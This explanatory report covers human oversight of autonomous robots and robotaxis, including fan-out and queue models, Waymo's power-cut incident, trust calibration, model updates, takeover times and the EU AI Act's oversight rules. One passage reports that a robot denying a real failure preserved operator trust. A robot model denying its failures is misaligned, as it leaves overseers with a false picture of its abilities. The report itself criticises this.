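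Eight people tested it in a simulation. The average number of switches fell from 6.4 with the earlier software to 5.5, and the workload score fell from 34.9 to 30.4, while the time hardly changed. None of these differences was statistically significant. Head position is also a crude measure of attention, since a person can face the screen and think about something else. And if the robot's sensors fail while the operator is looking away, neither can drive safely. Here the robot carried on in that situation, but it would be better for it to stop and sound an alarm.

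In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) combined the webcam with software that infers the operator's intended destination from the robot's distance and angle to each possible one. The system applies its rules in order of priority. First, an operator who isn't looking at the screen doesn't get control. Second, an operator who seems to be exploring a place of interest keeps control, however slowly the robot is moving. The system uses the speed error only if neither rule applies.

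Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster area. The researchers counted 9.9 conflicts per run with the old version and 4.8 with the new one, and the participants' own counts fell from 9.0 to 3.9. Switches fell from 28 to 16 per run, and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. Participants had blamed many of the collisions on the struggle for control. Time and overall workload did not change significantly.

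This is the best evidence that a robot should take the operator's attention and intentions into account, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The software also had prior information about the area, including the places worth exploring, which may be unknown in a collapsed building.

Another way to avoid conflicts is to require agreement before control changes hands. Panagopoulos and colleagues mention a system for manufacturing in confined spaces in which one partner proposes the change and the other must consent. *Negotiating Control* (2024) describes a module through which robot and operator agree on the level of autonomy during a task. However, consent takes time, and an operator who has left the desk can't give it, so such a system still needs a rule for emergencies.

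Designers can also decide some handovers in advance. In *MOSAIC*, the robots work autonomously whenever possible, but at selected points of interest they pause their mission and wait for the operator to suggest where to take a measurement. They don't have to estimate their chances of success there, because the engineers have already decided that a person should choose.

Both the operator and the robot seem to need a way to initiate a change of control. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) concludes from a simulated remote mission, with operators of varying experience, that people need to be able to intervene on their own initiative and that robots need to be able to ask for help. A robot that overestimates its competence won't ask, so someone else must be able to initiate the change.

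### A nuclear exercise without autonomy

Many professional responders use robots that have no autonomous mode to switch to. KHG, the emergency organisation of the German nuclear industry, has ground robots and drones that people control entirely by hand. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) took part as trainee operators in a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe, which they describe in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*.

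In the main mission, the operator drove a tracked robot to a mock-up of a contaminated room and opened the door by hooking a wire loop over the handle and reversing. Inside, the robot's arm had to take the lid off a shielded container, pick up an object the size of an AA battery and put it in the container. The operator then had to do everything in reverse to get out. A second person drove a small camera robot that gave another view.

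The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed guidance from a colleague standing near the robot to get it out safely, which would not be possible in a radioactive building. As the trainees grew tired, they made many unnecessary movements. In the ask-for-help rule, this means that q fell during the mission, so a robot that does not account for its operator getting worse over the hour will ask for help too often.

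Chiou and colleagues conclude that the demands on the operator's attention limited performance most, and they recommend adding autonomous functions gradually, with a person still able to take over. The exercise supports their conclusion more than their recommendation, because nobody tried the mission with a partly autonomous robot. KHG's staff also wanted simple, reliable machines and were wary of functions that nobody had tested thoroughly. The same caution affected the response to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, where operators drove robots entirely by hand even when the robots could do part of the work autonomously.

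## How many robots can one person look after?

In the nuclear exercise in Karlsruhe, two people drove two robots. But if robots work alone most of the time, one person can look after several and help whichever one gets stuck. A simple formula estimates how many, assuming that the robots never need help at the same moment. That assumption can fail. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of driverless taxis probably needed help within a few hours.

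### How researchers measure workload

The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks operators to rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly the task went. In the original version, each rating r runs from 0 to 100. The operator also compares the six items in pairs and chooses the one that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, so the score is

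W = Σ w·r / 15

where w is how often the operator chose an item. Suppose an operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 70, 60, 50 and 30, in the order above, and chooses the items 5, 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times. The score is 66, but the plain average of the ratings is only 50. Many researchers leave out the comparisons, so scores from different studies may not mean the same thing.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that operators fill in the questionnaire after finishing a task, so software can't use it to adjust the work while they are doing it. A second task, such as remembering numbers, gives a more immediate measure, but it adds work, which makes it unsuitable for somebody supervising real robots.

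Body signals can measure workload continuously. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people did a simulated supervision job at three levels of demand while wearing a heart and breathing monitor, motion trackers, an eye tracker and two armbands. These signals are ambiguous because a heart also beats faster in hot weather. Different measures of workload can also disagree. Pan and colleagues' participants reported less workload when the robot helped more, but they did not reliably tap their rhythm any better.

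One of the three levels was underload, or having too little to do, which Hunt and colleagues note can harm an operator's engagement and vigilance. An assistant who has been idle for an hour may be slow to notice or understand a request. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) estimated the workload of people supervising delivery drones. Their estimated workload never came near the overload threshold of 60, and it fell with each successive uneventful task, in one trial by almost 10 points. Boredom or practice may explain the decline.

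Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a required 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company's letter to Senator Markey includes data on how well people respond at the end of a shift.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise while all of them keep performing acceptably. The usual estimate is

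fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get a robot working again. If each robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the estimate is that one operator can look after 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots. While the first robot works, the operator helps the other nine for a minute each, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

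Real robots don't take turns so neatly. Two may get stuck in the same minute, and none in the next five. A finite-source queue, which engineers also use for a repairer looking after a fixed group of machines, can show the effect. In its simplest form, both times vary randomly with an exponential distribution, so short times are common and very long ones rare. The probability that n of the ten robots are standing still is then

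P(n) = P(0) × 10!/(10 − n)! × (1/9)ⁿ

The probabilities for n = 0 to 10 must add up to 1, which makes P(0) about 0.17. The operator therefore has nothing to do 17% of the time, and solves 0.83 problems a minute on average. A working robot asks for help every 9 minutes on average, so an average of 0.83 × 9, or about 7.5, robots must be working to produce that many requests. The other 2.5 are stopped, with 0.83 getting help and about 1.7 waiting, so the average wait is 1.7/0.83, or about 2 minutes.

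If all ten robots stop at once and each needs exactly one minute of help, the last one waits 9 minutes.

The operator also has to work out what is happening around a robot they haven't looked at for a while. If this takes half a minute, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out estimate falls to 7. The table shows the queue model's predictions for different numbers of robots, and for an operator who keeps all ten despite the extra half minute.

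| Robots | Time per request | Operator busy | Robots working | Robots standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 minute | 48% | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1 minute | 83% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 minutes |
| 15 | 1 minute | 98% | 8.8 | 6.2 | 5.3 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes | 96% | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.2 minutes |

Going from ten robots to fifteen adds only 1.3 working robots. The extra half minute lengthens the wait about as much as adding five robots does, so a display that quickly shows why a robot stopped can be very valuable.

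The best number also depends on what can happen while a robot waits. A warehouse robot that stands still for two minutes loses two minutes of work, but an underwater robot might drift into a net. Hunt and colleagues say the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal number is impractical.

### One commander and a hundred robots

An operator can supervise many more robots by commanding them as a group. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) reports that perceived workload rises with the number of drones, but can stay constant if the control method doesn't address each drone individually. In one foraging task, people gave about the same number of instructions whatever the size of the swarm.

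Adams, Hamell and Walker studied a much more realistic case in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). OFFSET, a DARPA programme, tested robot swarms at US Army urban training sites. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the CCAST team's fleet for the final exercise had 44 ground robots and 139 small multi-rotor drones. The swarm commander chose a "play", as in the Playbook system, and could make minor adjustments.

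Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes, according to the researchers' university, Oregon State. In the final exercise they also wore sensors, and software estimated their overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that it stayed there for only a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

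This is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots during a mission, but weaker evidence that someone could do so for a full shift every day. The missions succeeded even though the commander crossed the overload threshold, so the threshold seems to be more of a warning than a point at which people fail.

"One person" can also be misleading, because large swarms need other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. One of them, the swarm health engineer, monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. There were also field staff. An organisation that counted only the person giving commands would underestimate its staffing costs.

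A DARPA contest in underground exploration allowed each team only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found, so the team made it easier to intervene. The supervisor's workload grew substantially as the team added robots, but small interface improvements then reduced it drastically.

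Workload can also depend on how many robots the operator had a moment ago. Hunt and colleagues had 34 people watch seven-second clips of simulated drones, name the colour of the one that disappeared, and rate their workload. Compared with when the number of drones had stayed the same, people rated their workload as equal or lower after a small increase. They rated it as equal or higher after a small decrease, as if some of the earlier strain remained.

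This pattern disappeared with jumps of eight or more drones, and Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset. That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it measured only accuracy and self-reports. The participants also only watched drones, whereas supervisors of real swarms spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

### How many assistants serve how many taxis

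Remote assistants for driverless taxis usually answer one car's question at a time. By Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants answer requests as they arrive rather than each watching a fixed group of cars. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas.

The ratio of 43 includes cars that are parked or charging, so each assistant may serve fewer active cars. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of assistants to operating cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). Markey had also asked the other companies for their ratios, but Aurora gave no number and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

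Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask for help, but its staffing limits how much help they can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The actual average must be lower, because assistants also spend time waiting for requests.

Waits are shorter when many assistants share requests. If two operators share twenty robots like those in the fan-out example, the average wait falls from 2.0 minutes to 1.4, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a queue. A team of 70 evens out random variation in requests much better. But this works only if the cars need help for unrelated reasons, because an event that stops hundreds of cars puts them all in the same queue at once.

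### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco that left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant that it can proceed, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the state commission that regulates its passenger service. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began sending some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to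 park or return. The service resumed the next day, except in places that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

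The robotaxis made more than 1,500 stops, an average of about two per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA both give this figure as the number of stalled robotaxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings involved no long stop.

Still, the stops had serious effects. According to KQED, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that, according to the city's emergency director, dispatchers had called the hotline 31 times. SFCTA lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's roadside staff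 and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two.

Waymo kept the number of stops confidential at a January hearing but disclosed it three weeks later. It has not said how long cars blocked traffic. If 700 cars request help at once and 70 assistants need 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits roughly 4.5 minutes. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark traffic light and requested help again. The same assistants also have to serve Waymo's cars in other cities.

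Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's filing largely supports this, since nearly all the cars could eventually drive on. But the cars' software also contributed by producing far more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can compound beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Images from the day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so assistants may have needed to free certain cars first. Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue for others to test it.

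### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also tell cars that their whole region has a power cut, so that they need fewer confirmations. It introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and said after the power cut that it was adapting them to its current scale.

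The company also told city officials that it had given its hotline staff more training, created a system for prioritizing urgent problems, and become better at adding staff during major incidents. It did not say how many people it could add. Starting in July 2026, a state law requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

In August 2026, California approved an expansion of Waymo's service (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The commission's staff had first asked how Waymo would protect passengers during major disruptions. Citing the power cut, San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams. Staff rejected the objection because the Department of Motor Vehicles, not the commission, oversees safety on the road. The approval therefore doesn't show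 that Waymo has enough assistants for another emergency.

### Later disruptions in 2026

On 1 March, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED. A single car in the wrong place can do serious harm even without a surge of requests.

The Fourth of July disruption was more like the power cut. Waymo's cars blocked junctions as a crowd of more than 100,000 left San Francisco's waterfront after the fireworks. Some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, Entrepreneur reports. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) says dozens of cars stalled and several ran out of battery. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED (2026). Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed.

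These reports show that the queue for roadside crews also matters, but they don't show whether the cars were waiting for remote assistants. An assistant can tell a car which way to go but can't recharge it, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic. The changes Waymo made for dark traffic lights would not have solved this problem.

By that summer, Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars. Entrepreneur quotes a federal regulator who wrote in July that emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme", although the driverless-car industry calls them edge cases, meaning very unusual situations. The regulator is right for planning purposes, because a large fleet in many cities will regularly encounter emergencies, even though any one kind may be rare in a given city.

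### Ways to shorten the queue or make it safer

If ten cars request help at once and each needs one minute, the average wait is 4.5 minutes in any order, but a priority queue lets the operator help a car blocking an ambulance immediately instead of after up to 9 minutes. If the requests differ in length, answering the short ones first also reduces the average. With one six-minute request and four one-minute requests, the average wait is 6 minutes if the long one comes first and 2 minutes if it comes last. Length alone is a poor rule, though, because the long request may be the most urgent. In a line of stalled cars, for example, it makes sense to start with the front car even if its request takes the longest.

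Delays do less harm when a robot can wait safely. A car that pulls over before asking for help can wait several minutes without blocking anyone. Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a safe stop should include a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live lane is not safe. But a car in a traffic jam may have nowhere to pull over, and it uses up its battery while it waits. An underwater robot also uses up its battery if it has to hold its position against a current. Robots therefore need to ask for help while they still have enough space and energy to stop safely.

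When many robots have the same problem, the best remedy is to give them all one answer. Answering 700 identical questions at 30 seconds each takes almost six hours of staff time, whereas one person needs only a few minutes to mark a region as having no power. But one wrong answer then affects every car, so it is safer to tell the cars a shared fact, such as that the traffic lights are out, and have each one check its own junction than to tell them all to go.

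Spare staff help only if they can start quickly. In San Francisco, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests rose, so anyone who needed an hour to reach a desk would have arrived too late. Supervisors and trainers already in the building could step in sooner. Permanently employing enough assistants for the worst day would leave most of them with too little to do on ordinary days, which brings back the problem of underload. A company can also reduce demand, for example by taking cars off the road as soon as requests begin to rise.

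Companies could test in advance how well these measures work together. Law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author propose that regulators require robotaxi companies to rehearse different emergencies in simulations, Smart Cities Dive reports. A simulation would reveal more than a written plan, especially if it included blocked roads, a failed phone network and a shortage of tow trucks.

### Why fewer requests can still mean hard work

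As robots improve, they usually learn to handle the common, simple problems first. Motional, which develops driverless cars, reports in its letter to Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. The share fell to about 6% after the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional also says it can use plans reviewed by its assistants as training data, so each answer may help prevent similar requests.

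Motional gives only shares, not totals, but an example shows how such a change can affect the workload. Suppose that 90 out of 100 requests concern obstacles and take half a minute each, while the other 10 take three minutes each, for a total of 75 minutes. If the 10 long requests stay the same and obstacle requests fall to 6% of all requests, fewer than 11 requests remain. They still take about 30 minutes, because the average time per request has grown from 0.75 minutes to 2.85.

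Requests have fallen by 89%, but the work has fallen by only 60%. If a company also cut its staff by 89%, each remaining assistant would have almost four times as much work as before. They would also get less practice, because the easy cases that once helped them learn the job would be gone.

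## When do operators trust a learning robot too much or too little, and can they still take over?

As a robot improves, its operator has fewer reasons to check on it and gets less practice at helping it. An operator who trusts a capable robot too little keeps doing work that the robot could do better, while one who trusts it too much may notice a failure late and then have to take over without knowing what has happened.

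### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is something the operator does, such as letting the inspection robot brush a weld unwatched. Trust influences that decision, especially when the robot is too complex to understand fully, but so do other factors. An operator who distrusts the robot may still leave it alone because another robot needs help more urgently.

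Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on a machine inappropriately, and disuse when they reject what it can do. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as a state in which neither occurs.

Operators need to know which tasks the robot does well, not only its average success rate. Suppose the inspection robot properly cleans 95% of straight welds but only 60% of welds in corners, while the operator properly cleans 90% of either kind by hand. If 70% of the welds are straight, the robot's overall success rate is 84.5%. An operator who knows only that average will do everything by hand and succeed on 90% of the welds. If the operator also knows that the robot is weak in corners, they can do those by hand and leave it the straight welds, which raises the total to 93.5%.

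Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Pan and colleagues asked participants about eight aspects of the robot's capacity, plus a single question with a ten-point scale. Participants trusted the robot more when it contributed more to the movement. The researchers note that trust is hard to measure objectively, because body signals and brain scans also respond to things other than trust.

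Reliance is easier to observe. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) gave people a second task and let them choose between sending a delivery robot out alone and driving it by hand. A statistical model treated trust as a hidden state that changed with the robot's performance and influenced the person's choices. The model's estimates corresponded to participants' reported trust, so behaviour and questionnaires can give similar measures of trust.

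Operators' reported trust is more likely to differ from how much they rely on the robot when they have little choice, for example because the workload is too high to drive it by hand. A rating at the end of a session can also miss a moment of doubt halfway through. Questionnaires usually measure trust in the robot as a whole, while the operator has to decide whether to rely on it for a particular weld.

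### When experience misleads

Operators learn what a robot can do mostly by watching it, and that experience can become obsolete as the robot keeps learning. Jürgen Beyerer, who heads the working group behind the German white paper, says in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in hazardous environments* that even an experienced operator can't always recognise in time that a robot needs help. If the robot learns, he adds, it is also difficult to judge how its competence has changed. When it works and learns alone for months, nobody can predict how far its characteristics will shift, or in which direction.

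The robot looks the same after an update, so the operator has to notice the change from its results. If its success rate falls from 95% to 85%, failures rise from one to three in 20 tasks on average, but there is still an 18% chance that the operator sees no more than one in the next 20. An operator who checks only every fifth task needs 100 tasks to see 20 results.

An update can cause trouble even if it makes the system better overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with an online game in which a program judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its judgement, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or use a tool that was always right and earn nothing. The program was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as misjudging blue squares, so players could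 learn when not to trust it.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If the update made the program fail on objects it used to judge correctly, players did worse than with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

The payoffs explain how a more accurate program can do harm. A player who knows the original errors perfectly accepts 80% of the judgements and earns 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose that after the update all the errors, now 15% of the total, fall among the objects this player trusts. Until the player notices, the average is

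0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

Bansal and colleagues measure such changes with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

If the inspection robot's old policy cleaned 80 of 100 test welds, and the new one cleans 85 but only 68 of the original 80, the compatibility score C is 68/80, or 0.85. An operator relying on experience with the old policy would wrongly expect the robot to clean the other 12. Bansal and colleagues also retrained ordinary prediction programs on 25 times as much data. The programs became better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

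Engineers can discourage new errors during training by minimising

L + λD

where L is the usual measure of error, D is the same measure counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ is a weight. If λ is 1, an error on one of those examples counts double. A moderate weight made updates more compatible without much loss of performance, while a high one could cost more. These experiments involved recommendations, not robots, but an operator who approves a robot's proposals is in a similar position.

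Trust can follow a robot's abilities when people see the results directly. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 40 people each spend five sessions teaching a robot to recognise household objects and then testing it. Half had a robot that trained only on the newest objects and forgot the earlier ones. Its accuracy fell from about 50% to 27%, and trust fell too, averaging 1.9 out of 5 over all the sessions. The other half had a robot designed to limit forgetting. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, and trust remained steady, averaging 2.8. Workload was low and similar in both groups, so people could not tell from the effort of teaching that a robot was getting worse.

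Trust can also rise when the robot isn't improving. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. It also cites studies of dancers and logistics professionals who gained trust as they learned to anticipate a machine's peculiarities. Knowing these peculiarities helps people decide when to rely on the machine, but an update that is incompatible with what they have learned can make that knowledge useless.

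An operator's role also affects trust. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) assigned people either to teach a virtual robot or only to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from frequent mistakes to almost none. The teachers' trust was more resilient at first, and they later trusted the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more credit for its progress. The researchers controlled the robot's performance, so the difference in trust came from people's roles rather than the robot's ability. An operator who has spent weeks correcting a robot may therefore judge it more favourably than a colleague who has only watched.

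### Too little trust and too much

A well-known example of low trust comes from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where operators drove robots by hand after the accident of March 2011. According to Chiou and colleagues' study of mixed-initiative control, the robots' autonomous functions went unused because the industry did not trust them. The operators were plant workers with only brief training who typically drove for many hours in protective suits, sometimes while radiation alarms went off. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and Okada report that operators from TEPCO, which runs the plant, practised in a laboratory before one of the robots arrived on 20 June.

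Whether this was too little trust depends on how much damage a failure would have done. In CIO's *Robotics industry learns from successes, failures*, the roboticist Taskin Padir defends the use of remotely operated robots in the later clean-up. A robot whose collision avoidance failed could crash into structures inside the reactor and cause more damage. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 100 missions when it drives itself and in 10 when a person drives it, but each autonomous failure does five times as much damage. The total damage is then 25 units for autonomous driving and 10 for manual driving, so the person should drive despite failing twice as often.

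Distrust tends to last because an operator who never uses a function doesn't find out whether it works. Operators would do better to try the function where a failure does little harm, such as in a training building or a corridor the robot has already mapped.

Operators may keep trusting a system too much until something goes wrong. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its satellite antenna soon came loose. The navigation system then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated the change only in small letters on a display. The officers had found the system reliable and did not properly check its position against other instruments. More than a day later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board named their overreliance on the automation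 as a cause. A robot's competence can also change without an obvious sign after an update, although the ship's system did not learn.

People may follow a robot even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

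### Taking over after a long wait

An operator who relies on a robot looks at it less often and knows less about what it is doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the system had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after it failed. They had noticed the basic information but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was the change from working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

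Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found a similar pattern across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. For the inspection robot, that would be the step from marking possible cracks to deciding which welds to inspect again.

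This trade-off may not apply everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it among professional operators in a nuclear power-plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Trained crews doing realistic work may be better at staying informed than participants in simpler laboratory tasks.

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated driving, and they depend on what counts as taking over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, many of them involving urgent situations, in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene. Eriksson and Stanton tested drivers who were in no hurry in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had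 been reading, and the slowest driver took about 26 seconds.

Drivers take much longer to regain good control of a car than to touch the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 10 metres a second, a car travels 27 metres in 2.7 seconds but 400 metres in 40 seconds. A half-second link delay adds only 5 metres to that. The drivers in these studies were already sitting at the wheel, whereas a remote operator may first have to find out which robot needs help and where it is.

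A robot therefore shouldn't depend on a person to deal with sudden danger. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. The safety driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. An attentive driver might have had time to brake.

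*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the problem that remote assistants face as driverless cars improve. Automation leaves people with the hardest cases and gives them less practice. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. Telling them to watch more closely doesn't help much, because even motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

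Operators can keep some practice at taking over by supervising several robots. Suppose each robot does 20 tasks a day and needs help with one in a hundred. An operator with one robot takes over once every five days, while an operator with ten does so twice a day.

### Confidence displays, explanations and drills

The robot can show how confident it is, so the operator knows when to pay attention. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested such a display with 59 drivers in a simulated snowstorm. Drivers who saw the car's uncertainty trusted it less and took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

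Better-calibrated trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing people a program's confidence helped them judge when to rely on it, but did not make the decisions they made with it more accurate. The display can improve those decisions only if the person has relevant knowledge that the program lacks.

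The displayed confidence must also remain accurate after an update. With the payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' game, a player should accept a judgement if the program has more than an 80% chance of being right. If the program accurately displays 90% confidence, accepting earns 2 cents on average. If, after an update, it still displays 90% but is right only 75% of the time, accepting loses 1 cent on average.

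Mangalindan and colleagues found that long explanations worked best for restoring trust after the delivery robot failed, while denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust. A robot that denies a real failure may keep the operator's trust, but the operator then has a worse idea of what the robot can do. This is a reason not to judge a robot's messages by how much trust they produce.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not improve the joint performance of person and program more than simply displaying the program's confidence did.

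A robot's apologies and expressions also have a limited effect on trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that, in construction-style tasks, success quickly raised trust and failure sharply lowered it. Facial and spoken expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. People were less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. The paper suggests that, after repeated errors, a robot should start verifying its work, ask a person for confirmation or switch to a safer mode. These responses are more useful than an apology because they reduce the harm from the next error.

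People can also misjudge how much a failure matters. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites evidence that trust usually falls most after the first failure and less after later ones. But an operator can learn much more about a robot's success rate from a run of failures than from a single one. A display of recent results, counted separately for each kind of task and reset after each update, would give the operator better evidence than memory does.

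Drills address the loss of practice. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems tested 110 drivers in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (2017). Preparation helped more in the first takeover than in a later one, presumably because the first gave everyone some practice. Drills should therefore matter most for operators who rarely take over. A weekly 15-minute drill takes only 0.6% of a 40-hour week.

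A drill can also prepare operators for an update. Engineers can run the old and new policies on the same test cases and pick out those where only the new one fails. In the earlier example, these would be the 12 welds that the robot no longer cleans. Operators could practise on those cases in a simulator before the new policy goes into service.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

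- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A stop switch alone does not meet the last requirement. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, warns that a stop command can leave a system in an unsafe state, and recommends defining a safe state and testing the transition to it. The guide adds that Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary support and to choose people with the right competence, training and authority.

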